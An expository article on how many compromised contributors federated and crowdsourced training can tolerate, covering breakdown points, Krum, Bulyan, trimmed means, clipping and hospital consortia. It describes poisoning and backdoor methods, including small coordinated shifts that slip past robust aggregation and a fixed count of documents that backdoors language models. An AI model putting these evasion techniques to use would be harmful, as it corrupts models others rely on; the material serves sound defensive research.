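# How many compromised contributors a training dataset can tolerate

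## Contributors, corruption and the breaking point of an average

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples such as sentences, photographs, keystrokes and ratings of one answer against another. Developers rarely produce enough examples themselves, so they pool them from people and institutions they mostly do not know. Some of those contributors may send material meant to damage the model or make it serve their own purposes, which security researchers call poisoning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Its real-world cases include Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and that Microsoft took down in 2016 after less than a day, and several campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam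 filter.

The number of compromised contributors a dataset can tolerate depends a good deal on what counts as a contributor. Here, a contributor is any person, device, institution or website whose data or model updates enter training. A contributor is compromised if an attacker chooses or alters its input.

### Three ways of pooling training material

Federated learning trains a shared model while leaving each contributor's data where it is. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for phones, whose owners type and photograph things they would not want on a company's servers. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which contains the changes to the model. The contributor, or client, can be a device or a whole organisation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated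 Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual number of clients at 2 to 100 for organisations and up to ten billion for devices. One bad client may matter a great deal among ten hospitals but not at all among the phones. In either setting the developer can check very little, because the server has no access to the clients' data. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides the individual updates and shows the server only their sum.

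By contrast, a developer who scrapes text and images from the public web can read any item and can search and filter them all, but cannot easily establish who contributed them. A contributor may be a site owner, an encyclopedia editor or someone posting in a forum, and fifty sites that carry the same claim may belong to fifty people or to one. There is also too much material for people to read more than a sample.

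In crowd rating, paid workers or users of a product label examples or say which of two answers they prefer. The contributor is in practice an account. The developer sees every rating and can compare several people's ratings of the same item. But a rating is a judgment, so a rater who disagrees with the others may be careless or dishonest, but may also be right.

### One round of federated learning

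Federated training proceeds in rounds, and most of the mathematics on compromised contributors concerns what happens inside one. In the procedure of McMahan and colleagues, called federated averaging, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each the current model, which is a long list of numbers known as parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few passes, which shifts the numbers. It returns the shifted model, or equivalently just the shift (the update). The server averages what comes back, and the average is the starting point of the next round. If client *k* holds *n*ₖ examples, the clients in the average hold *n* between them, and *w*ₖ is the model that client *k* returns, then

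new model = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · *w*ₖ

so that a client with twice the data gets twice the weight.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Under Google's older system, 6,500 phones took part in each of 3,000 rounds over 38 days. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 8.5 million contributed, each in a little over two rounds on average. If all phones are weighted equally, each one makes up about 0.015% of a round's average.

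An attacker who controls a phone can corrupt this process at two points. Data poisoning means feeding false examples to the phone's unmodified training software. Model poisoning means tampering with the update, and it gives the attacker at least as much power, because false data does harm only through the update it produces. In Google's newer system, as Daly and colleagues describe it, phones upload encrypted training examples, and sealed hardware on the server, whose contents the operator cannot read, does the training. A compromised phone could still upload false examples, but it no longer computes the update.

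### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

Suppose each of a hundred clients reports a single number instead of a whole model. Ninety-nine are honest and report 10, and one is compromised and reports 1,010. The mean is (99 × 10 + 1,010) / 100 = 20, twice the honest value. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is still 10.

The attacker could have moved the mean to any value *t*, not only 20, by having the one compromised client report 100*t* − 990. A report of 4,010 gives a mean of 50, and a report of 99,010 gives 1,000. The median depends on how many reports lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are, so moving it arbitrarily far requires many compromised clients. With an even number of reports, the median is the midpoint of the middle two. If 49 of the hundred clients are compromised and all report extreme values on the same side, both middle reports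 are still honest. A 50th compromised client gives the attacker control of one of the middle reports, which is enough to move the median anywhere.

Statisticians express this difference as a breakdown point, the fraction of corrupt inputs at which a method's error can become arbitrarily large. Definitions vary slightly. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) uses the smallest fraction that breaks the method, which is 1/(*N* + 1) for the mean when one bad observation is added to *N* good ones, and one half for the median. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) in effect uses the largest fraction that does not break the method, which is always zero for the mean, while for the median it is one third with three reports and 0.4 with ten. As the number of reports grows, both definitions approach the values usually quoted, zero for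 the mean and one half for the median.

No sensible rule has a breakdown point above one half. If 51 clients report 1,010 and 49 report 10, the server can't tell from the numbers alone which group is honest. A rule that always answers 10 has a breakdown point of one, but only because it ignores every report. Statisticians exclude such rules by requiring that the answer rise by five when every report rises by five. Krum and related aggregation rules, which choose among whole model updates, have the same one-half limit.

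Even when an estimator has a high breakdown point, an attacker can shift its result without reaching that point. Honest clients never all report exactly 10, because their data differ. Suppose the honest reports are spread evenly from 8 to 12, and 20 of the hundred clients are compromised and report something huge. The median rises to about 10.5 because the top twenty reports are false. With 49 compromised clients, it rises to just under 12. The median stays within the honest range, but the attacker chooses where in that range it falls, and can move it further when the honest reports vary more.

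*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that the plain average was still the only aggregation rule in practical use. One reason is accuracy. A median of model updates is taken separately for each parameter and discards much of the information from unusual but honest clients. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, divided among 1,000 clients, the average produced a model that was 86.6% accurate, compared with 84.2% for the median. Another reason is privacy. A server that sees only the sum of the updates can calculate their mean but not their median. Avent and colleagues describe a way to approximate one kind of median with a handful of secure sums, but leave open which other rules could work under that protocol.

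### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general. In an early example that NIST recounts, researchers trained spam filters on spam stuffed with words from legitimate emails, and the filters began to reject legitimate mail. In federated learning, such attacks usually require a large percentage of the clients, and routine measurements of accuracy usually reveal them. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less sure that developers would notice, because a developer who has never seen the clean model does not know that it would have scored 85%, and may take a poisoned model's 78% or 82% for the best that the data allow. That seems right for small losses, but a collapse in accuracy would be hard to miss.

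Other attackers want the model to be wrong about one thing, such as a particular photograph, company or historical claim. Someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, so that the service would misclassify that family. The model can still be right about everything else, so a general accuracy score gives little warning.

A backdoor is behaviour chosen by an attacker that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The 2017 attack BadNets added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. A developer who does not know the trigger has no reason to test for it. The terminology is loose, and Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms.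 They also describe "semantic" backdoors, in which the trigger occurs naturally. For example, a model might classify every green car as a bird.

The breakdown point applies to untargeted attacks, which aim for an arbitrarily large error. Someone planting a backdoor needs only a modest shift in one direction, which can hide within the ordinary differences between honest clients, as the median of 10.5 did. This is why defences against untargeted attacks often fail against other kinds, and why a proof that a rule tolerates nearly half its clients being corrupt may offer little assurance about backdoors.

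### Fractions, counts and shares of the data

Some limits on corruption are fractions and others are counts, and only a fractional limit makes a larger dataset harder to attack. If an attack requires compromising 1% of contributors, the attacker needs 10 out of 1,000 but 10,000 out of a million, so recruiting honest contributors is a real defence. If it requires 50 poisoned documents whatever the size of the collection, adding honest documents doesn't help, even though it lowers the poisoned share from 5% of a thousand documents to 0.005% of a million. Experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of quite different sizes point to a fixed count.

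Both could occur. Honest reports dilute a false one when they are about the same quantity. If the number of honest reports of 10 rises from 99 to 999, the false report of 1,010 moves the mean only to 11. But if a trigger is a phrase that no honest author writes, honest text contains no evidence against what the model learns from the poisoned text, so it cannot dilute the effect.

A fraction can also obscure how much work an attack takes. Published attacks on federated learning have assumed that the adversary controls up to 25% of clients. In a consortium of twenty hospitals, that is five. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that it would be 250 million phones for Gboard, which has around a billion installations.

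A small fraction of contributors can supply a large fraction of the data. Take a hundred contributors again, of whom 99 supply 100 examples each and one supplies 9,900. That one contributor supplies half of the data, so it also carries half of the weight under federated averaging. To pull the mean from 10 to 20, it now needs to report only 30 instead of 1,010, which looks far less suspicious. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that clients declare the size of their own datasets and the server has no effective way to check, so a client can claim data it doesn't have. Equal weights, or a cap on the amount any one client may contribute, would remove much of this advantage, but the model would learn less from honest clients who do have more data.

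A few people normally do most of the work in crowdsourced datasets, so an attacker who could choose whom to bribe could corrupt much of the data through a few busy contributors. For *INFOTABS* (2020), a dataset of inferences drawn from tables, the 40 busiest annotators did about 90% of the work, though 121 people worked on the training portion alone. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 annotators labelled Icelandic blog comments, with a mean of 113.7 comments each but a median of only 27.5. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) cites a collection of more than 400,000 sentences from 387 writers, an average of over a thousand each, and notes that a few people typically produce the vast majority of the data in such projects.

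The opposite distortion is the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many separate contributors. Giving every account the same weight limits the influence of a single large supplier, but gives more influence to an attacker who controls a thousand accounts. A poisoning rate for web data is even more ambiguous because it may refer to sites, documents or tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and one long document can hold as many tokens as hundreds of short ones.

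A statement such as "the model tolerates 10% corruption" therefore means little unless we know what the 10% is a percentage of. The questions for each case below are whose honesty the limit depends on, what unit corruption is counted in, and which attack the limit holds against.

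## The honest-majority assumption: Krum and related rules

Most proofs about compromised contributors in federated learning assume that attackers make up less than half of the participants. The idea of a limit on the dishonest fraction comes from earlier work on computers that have to agree with one another. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals who communicate only by messenger and must settle on one plan, although some of them are traitors who may tell anyone anything. They proved that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. Computer scientists have since used "Byzantine" for any participant that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction.

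Three generals may fail to agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives "attack", but the second tells him that the commander's order was "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He must obey the order he received, since the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey his own order. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. The argument extends to larger groups if each of the three stands for up to a third of the generals, so coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a lieutenant can then show his colleague the signed order he received.

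### Why a trusted server changes the limit to one half

The two-thirds condition exists because a traitor can send different messages to different generals. In federated learning, each client sends one update to one server, and the server sends the same new model to everyone, so agreement is automatic. Only the generals' other requirement remains, which is that a few traitors should not be able to bring about a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues did not define "bad", but suggested using a majority vote or a median.

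Krum and related rules depend on an honest server. A developer who does not want to rely on one machine could run several copies of the server, but the copies would then have to agree, which is the Byzantine generals problem.

With an honest server, the limit becomes one half, the same as the highest useful breakdown point. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with two equal groups of contributors, one reporting −1 and the other +1. Suppose a method guaranteed, with probability at least two thirds, an answer within one half of the honest value even when half of the contributors are corrupt. If the first group is honest, the answer must lie between −1.5 and −0.5. If the second is honest, it must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so with probability at least one third a single answer would have to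 lie in both ranges, which is impossible because they do not overlap. Collecting more data from each contributor or using a randomised method does not help.

The argument assumes that the server has only the reports to go on. A server with some clean data of its own can compute a trusted update and give more weight to clients whose updates point the same way, as the 2021 method FLTrust does. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes this as often impractical for phones, because the server has no labelled data and collecting some would undermine the reason for leaving the data on the phones.

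Below one half, protection weakens gradually. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its worst case: the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates. They call this the robustness coefficient. If *f* of *n* contributors are corrupt, no rule can have a coefficient below

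*f* / (*n* − 2*f*)

To see why, suppose *f* contributors report 1 and the other *n* − *f* report 0. If all the ones come from attackers, the honest contributors agree perfectly and the rule has to return 0. But the *f* attackers may instead be among those reporting 0. The honest reports are then *f* ones and *n* − 2*f* zeros, with a mean of *f*/(*n* − *f*) and a variance of *f*(*n* − 2*f*)/(*n* − *f*)². The full set of reports is the same in both cases, so the rule still returns 0, and its squared error divided by this variance is *f*/(*n* − 2*f*).

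With 100 contributors, the lower limit is 0.125 for 10 attackers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. Its square root gives the unavoidable error, which grows from about a third of the honest standard deviation to almost five times it. A rule that "tolerates 49%" can therefore return a result far from what the honest contributors sent, even though its error is bounded.

### Krum, step by step

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, the best-known rule that relies on an honest majority. In the paper's setting, each client, or worker, estimates the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which the model's error changes fastest.

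They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That works against one attacker but not against two. One sends a huge value, which drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other reports exactly that average, which always has the smallest total. Another option is to look at every possible group of *n* − *f* updates and keep the most tightly packed one, but the number of groups grows exponentially. Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbours:

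1. For every pair of updates, compute the squared distance: subtract one from the other parameter by parameter, square the differences and add them up.
2. Give each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

Krum requires *n* to exceed 2*f* + 2. Each honest update can be compared with *n* − *f* − 1 other honest updates, so attackers cannot spoil its score by moving far away. A malicious update has at most *f* − 1 others like it, so at least two of the neighbours that count towards its score are honest, and it must stay near honest updates to score well. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) counts one more neighbour and works whenever *f* is below *n*/2.

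Suppose two of seven updates, each a single number, come from attackers, so Krum scores each update by its three nearest neighbours. The honest workers report 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16, which average 11. The attackers try the trick just described and report 125 and 30, where 30 is the average of all seven updates. The report of 10 scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, the sum of its squared distances to 9, 8 and 12. Among the other honest reports, 9 scores 11, 8 scores 21, 12 scores 29 and 16 scores 101. The attackers' reports of 30 and 125 score 920 and 33,675. Krum returns 10 because it has the lowest score.

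Suppose that both attackers report 14. The nearest neighbours of each are the other attacker, at distance zero, and the honest updates 12 and 16, each at a squared distance of 4. Each attacker's score is therefore 8, lower than the 9 for the honest update 10, so Krum returns 14. The table compares this with other rules. MultiKrum, which Blanchard and colleagues also suggested, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, here five. The median and the trimmed mean don't use the scores. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest reports and averages the rest.

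| Rule | Attackers report 30 and 125 | Both attackers report 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30 | 11.9 |
| Krum | 10 | 14 |
| MultiKrum | 11 | 11.8 |
| Median | 12 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.7 | 12 |

The honest average is 11, so Krum does well against the crude attack and worst of all against the subtle one. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so that training still makes progress. But their proof also assumes that honest workers draw their data independently from the same source and that their updates vary little compared with the length of the gradient. For seven workers with two corrupt, the honest spread must be less than about 14% of that length. In the example it is 2.8 against 11, or 26%, so the guarantee does not apply.

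The condition becomes stricter as the number of attackers grows. With a hundred workers, the formula allows a spread of about 5% of the gradient's size for 10 attackers and 0.3% for 48. Workers can reduce the spread by computing each update from more examples, but halving it takes four times as many. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a good model, so the condition is hardest to meet towards the end.

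### Medians, trimmed means and Bulyan

Some rules treat each parameter separately, so they don't need distances between whole updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed the two main ones, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. If most workers are honest, the median of each parameter lies within the range of the honest values, though the combined update may be one that no worker sent. The trimmed mean drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If at most *f* workers are corrupt, any corrupt values left after trimming also lie within the honest range.

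Both rules ignore the relations between parameters. An attacker can shift every parameter a little in a harmful direction, and the combined change can be large even though no single value looks unusual.

Krum has the opposite weakness. It can miss a large change to a single parameter because it adds up the differences over all the parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is 10. An attacker who changes one parameter by 1, a hundred times the usual difference, raises the distance only to about 10.05. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) described this problem and proposed Bulyan, which combines the two approaches. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has *n* − 2*f* of them. Then, for each parameter, it averages the *n*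 − 4*f* values nearest the median of that set. This second step removes large changes to single parameters that Krum missed.

Bulyan needs at least 4*f* + 3 workers, so it tolerates slightly less than a quarter of them being corrupt. It needs this many because all the attackers' updates may survive the first step, and honest updates must still form a majority in the second. With 51 workers, 12 of them attackers, the first step keeps 27 updates, of which 12 may be corrupt. In the example with seven workers, Bulyan could tolerate one attacker but not two.

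*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the proved bounds for the median and the trimmed mean, and Bareilles and colleagues give the tightest ones for Krum and MultiKrum. Their formulas give the following robustness coefficients for a hundred workers, where lower is better.

| Rule | 10 attackers | 40 attackers |
|---|---|---|
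| Limit for any rule | 0.125 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, at most | 0.84 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median, at most | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum, at most | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| MultiKrum, at most | 2.6 | 17.3 |

All but the first row are upper bounds, so the real worst case may be better and the order of the rules may change as the proofs improve. The trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee when there are few attackers but loses that advantage when there are many. Krum has the weakest guarantee with 10 attackers, but with 40 its bound is almost level with MultiKrum's and about half that of the other two rules. Bareilles and colleagues also prove that Krum's coefficient with 10 attackers is at least 1.2, nearly ten times the lower limit for any rule, and it remains close to 1 with a single attacker. This is because Krum returns one worker's update, which may be as far from the average as a typical update even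 if every worker is honest. MultiKrum reduces this problem, and practitioners have preferred it for years. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved in 2022, using a related measure, that a slight variant of MultiKrum is robust, and Bareilles and colleagues put bounds on MultiKrum's own robustness coefficient in 2026.

### Small shifts inside the honest spread

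The early attacks on these rules used large values, which are easy to discard. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers could do more damage with small ones. The attack works much like the two reports of 14. Each corrupt worker computes an honest update, and the attackers use these updates to estimate the average and standard deviation of every parameter across all workers, without seeing anyone else's data. They then all send the same update, with each parameter moved from the average by a fixed number of standard deviations.

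How far attackers can shift their values depends on how many honest workers' values already lie further out. When 24 of 50 workers are attackers, they need only two honest values beyond theirs to control the median. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, this allows a shift of 1.75 standard deviations. A smaller group of attackers can't shift them as far, but Baruch and colleagues found that one standard deviation could be enough.

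Krum is especially vulnerable because a malicious update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Suppose each of the *d* parameters varies independently among honest workers with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then typically 2*d*σ², because both deviate independently from the average. If an attacker shifts every parameter from the average by *z* standard deviations, the squared distance from the malicious update to an honest one is about (1 + *z*²)*d*σ², which is smaller for any *z* below 1. The attackers' updates are also identical, which lowers their scores further.

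Such a small shift does damage because the attackers repeat it in the same direction, whereas honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel out over many workers and rounds. The spread of honest updates may also be larger than the average update, especially for a single parameter. A shift of one standard deviation can then turn an update that would have improved the model into one that makes it worse.

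In the 2019 experiments, with roughly a fifth of the workers corrupt, accuracy on small photographs fell most under Krum and least under the plain average. Averaging dilutes the attack. If 24% of workers shift their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Averaging is still unsafe, because one worker can ruin the result by sending a huge update. An attacker who does not know which rule the server uses can have one worker send such an update and the rest use the small shift. Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors with even smaller shifts.

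### Momentum and clipping

If attackers hide inside the honest spread, one answer is to make the spread smaller. Under worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its updates instead of only the latest one:

*m*ₜ = β · *m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · *g*ₜ

Here *g*ₜ is the worker's new update, *m*ₜ is what it sends, and β is usually about 0.9. Random noise partly cancels in the running average. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model changes slowly, β = 0.9 reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 23% of the original, which leaves attackers correspondingly less room.

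The method needs workers who return often enough to build up an average. That is realistic when the workers are a few organisations, but not when they are phones like those that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model, which took part in little more than two rounds each. Momentum also does not average out lasting differences between the workers' data, because a hospital with unusual patients has them in every round.

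Another rule, centred clipping, limits how far any one update can pull the result. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed it in 2021. The server starts from a reference point *v*, such as the previous round's result, and moves any update farther than τ from *v* straight toward *v* until it is τ away. It then averages all the updates. Each worker can therefore move the result by at most τ/*n*, and *f* attackers together by at most *f*τ/*n*, however large their updates are.

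*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proved that centred clipping has a breakdown point of one half, which the method's inventors had left open. The proof sets τ from the variance of the honest updates and the distance between *v* and the honest average, neither of which the server knows. The paper's bound on centred clipping's robustness coefficient is 1.0 when 10% of clients are corrupt, which is better than Krum's, but rises to 79 when 40% are.

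They also found that a shortened update still influences the result, so attackers who all push in the same direction bias it whenever the honest updates differ at all. In one simulation, with 9 attackers among 19 clients, the result drifted towards the attackers even though the server had started from the true honest average. Their remedy is to give updates beyond τ no weight, which removes the attackers' influence in that simulation. On three standard image collections, it did better than competing rules in most cases. However, an honest client beyond τ also loses its influence, and attackers can still influence the result from inside the radius.

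### Guessing the number of attackers

Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all use *f* in their formulas, but the server does not know *f*. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens if it uses a guess, *f̂*, instead.

If the guess is too low, there may be no protection. They prove that a rule that is robust to *f̂* attackers can have an unlimited error when there is even one more, and that training can diverge. If the guess is high enough, the rule holds, but the attainable error grows in proportion to

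*f̂* / (*n* − *f* − *f̂*)

multiplied by a measure of how much the honest clients' data differ. No rule designed for *f̂* attackers can do better than this expression, and one combination of rules comes within a constant factor of it. With 16 clients and four attackers, the expression is 0.5 for a correct guess and 1.4 for a guess of seven. With no attackers at all, a guess of seven still gives 0.78, whereas a correct guess of zero gives 0.

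The experiment used the trimmed mean with 16 clients and the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attackers sent large random numbers. When four clients were corrupt and the clients' data were similar, a guess of four gave a model that was 75.8% accurate. A guess of three gave 25.7%, and a guess of two gave 9.9%, no better than chance for ten classes. With a guess of three, the rule drops three values from each end, so if all four random values for a parameter are on the same side of the honest ones, one stays in the average. That happens for about one parameter in eight, which is evidently enough to cause the sudden fall in accuracy.

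Guessing too high reduced accuracy much less. With four attackers, a guess of seven still gave 74.0% accuracy. With no attackers, the same guess lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 77.9%, though the loss was 22 points when the clients' data were very uneven. A developer whose clients have reasonably similar data should therefore err on the high side. Wang and colleagues find that their own rule stays robust if the server always assumes that about half of the clients are corrupt.

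Even an accurate estimate of the share of corrupt clients in the whole population may be wrong for a particular round, because the server usually samples only some of them. Suppose 20% of a very large pool of clients are corrupt and each round draws ten at random. In about one round in thirty, at least half of the ten will be corrupt, and no rule that relies on an honest majority has any guarantee for that round. With a hundred clients per round, at least half would practically never be corrupt.

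### How the rules perform in recent tests

Tripathi and colleagues compared nine rules in December 2025, again on CIFAR-10, using a small network and photographs spread very unevenly over 100 clients. Each round used ten clients. In the runs with an attack, two of the ten were corrupt. The figures are averages over all training rounds, including the early ones, so they are lower than the finished models' accuracy.

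With no attackers, Krum averaged 26.8% accuracy, while MultiKrum reached 51.7%, the trimmed mean 55.2% and the coordinate-wise median 48.0%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, did best at 57.8%. Each of these four rules was more accurate under every one of the six attacks tested than Krum was without an attack. Krum's accuracy hardly changed under attack, so measuring only the drop would make it look robust. Bulyan averaged 39.0% without an attack. Its guarantee did not apply, because tolerating two attackers requires at least 11 clients and each round had ten.

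An attack in the style of *A Little Is Enough*, which stayed within the normal variation of the honest updates, lowered the trimmed mean's score by 3.4 points, the geometric median's by 1.4 and MultiKrum's by less than 1. These losses are small compared with the differences between the rules themselves. A more elaborate attack, which mostly changed updates along directions in which training had already been moving, reduced the geometric median's score from 57.8% to 39.6% but left MultiKrum's at 51.0%. So the best rule without an attack was not the best under every attack, and a developer cannot know in advance which attack will be used.

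Distance-based rules treat closeness as a sign of honesty, but colluding attackers often send nearly identical updates, while honest clients with different data rarely do. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) therefore multiplies two scores. The first is higher for an update that is near the others, leaving out its very closest neighbours. The second measures how much the *f* updates in its immediate neighbourhood vary, counting the update itself, and is zero if they are identical. In the example with seven workers, the two reports of 14 would get no weight. Ergisi and colleagues found that the rule kept models accurate in some settings with very uneven data where established rules failed. An attacker who knows about the second score could make the corrupt updates differ a little, but spreading them out also makes them less likely to count as each other's close neighbours.

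## Hospitals that train one model together

Groups of hospitals that train a shared model are usually small. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) notes that the seven consortia in FLamby, a public collection of medical datasets for federated learning, each have two to six members. A six-member group can have at most two corrupt hospitals and still have an honest majority. But honest hospitals also differ from one another: one treats older patients, another has a different scanner, and a third sees mostly advanced disease. A rule that excludes outliers may therefore exclude an honest hospital instead of a corrupt one.

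A robust rule can fail even without an attacker if honest contributors' data differ. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which just over half of the clients report −1 and the rest report +1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return −1. They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest workers whose data differed, and with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with the three robust rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

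Attackers can exploit uneven data without fabricating updates. Karimireddy and his coauthors devised the mimic attack, in which every corrupt worker copies the update of one honest worker, so that worker's data count several times over. With five corrupt workers among 25 and very uneven data, plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median fell to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%.

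### Measuring honest differences

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how far such differences lower the one-half limit. They describe the differences with two numbers, *G* and *B*. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient that honest client *i* computes from its own data, and let *ḡ* be the average of the honest gradients. The clients satisfy (*G*, *B*)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible setting of the model's parameters,

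average of ‖*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*‖² ≤ *G*² + *B*² · ‖*ḡ*‖²

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. At the best shared model, *ḡ* is zero, so *G* limits how much the gradients disagree there. Further from that model, *ḡ* is longer, and *B* limits how fast the disagreement can grow with its length.

Suppose two hospitals fit a single number θ. The first hospital's data give a gradient of θ, which pulls θ towards 0. The second hospital's data have no bearing on θ, so its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is θ/2, and each hospital differs from it by θ/2, so the variance is θ²/4, the square of the average. The pair therefore satisfies the condition with *G* = 0 and *B* = 1. Earlier proofs set *B* to zero and relied on *G* alone. No fixed *G* works here because θ²/4 has no upper limit, so those proofs did not cover even ordinary regression.

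### The limit for six hospitals

Allouah and his coauthors proved that no training method can guarantee a bounded error unless

*f* / *n* < 1 / (2 + *B*²)

where *f* of the *n* clients are corrupt. Below that limit, the guaranteed error still cannot be smaller than

(1 / 8μ) · *f G*² / (*n* − (2 + *B*²) *f*)

The error here is the gap between the honest clients' average loss and its lowest possible value, and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of that average loss. The result assumes that *G* is above zero. For six hospitals, the formulas give these values.

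| *B* | Limit on the corrupt share | Corrupt hospitals allowed | *f* / (*n* − (2 + *B*²) *f*) with one corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 23.5% | 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0 | no finite bound |

With *B* = 1, the corrupt share must be below a third, so two corrupt hospitals out of six are too many. With *B* = 2, even one corrupt hospital out of six reaches the limit.

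The proof relies on two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose the six hospitals again fit a single number. The data from hospitals 1 and 2 point strongly to some distant value *z*, the data from hospitals 5 and 6 point just as strongly to 0, and the data from hospitals 3 and 4 point only very weakly to 0. If hospitals 5 and 6 are corrupt, the best answer for the honest four is close to *z*. If hospitals 1 and 2 are corrupt, it is 0. The server receives the same six sets of updates either way, so its answer must be off by about *z*/2 or more in at least one of the two cases.

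This defeats every method only if both groups of honest hospitals satisfy the dissimilarity condition. When hospitals 5 and 6 are corrupt, two honest hospitals send some gradient *g* and the other two send almost 0. Their average is *g*/2 and their variance is *g*²/4, so *B* must be at least 1. In general, *f* honest hospitals send *g* and *n* − 2*f* send almost 0, so the variance divided by the squared average is (*n* − 2*f*)/*f*. The construction is allowed when *B*² is at least this ratio, or equivalently when *f*/*n* is at least 1/(2 + *B*²). The weaker the pull of the uninformative hospitals, the further away *z* can be without exceeding *G*, so the error has no upper limit. With *B* = 0 there can be no uninformative hospitals, and the argument reduces to the one with two equal groups, which gives the one-half limit.

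A consortium will rarely know its *B*. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives 2(*L*/μ − 1) as the worst-case value of *B*², where *L* is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss. If *L* is ten times μ, *B*² could be as high as 18, which lowers the limit to 5%. A consortium would then need 21 hospitals to be sure of withstanding one corrupt member, although the true *B* may be much smaller.

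Known aggregation rules also fall short of the limit. Allouah and his coauthors prove that training succeeds if the rule's robustness coefficient multiplied by *B*² is below 1. A rule with the lowest possible coefficient would reach the limit exactly, but they know of no such rule. For ten attackers among a hundred clients, the trimmed mean's proved coefficient of 0.84 guarantees success for values of *B* up to 1.09, while the theoretical limit is 2.83.

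In one of their experiments, seven honest and three Byzantine workers fitted a linear regression. Each honest worker held one data point, different from the others', which is about as uneven as data can be. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it, and then took a trimmed mean. Training succeeded against four kinds of attack, including the mimic attack and the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, though attackers could slow it down. Theory with *B* = 0 could not explain this success because it does not cover regression. The experiment doesn't test the new limit, because the limit is on what any method can guarantee, and a method can do better than that on a particular problem.

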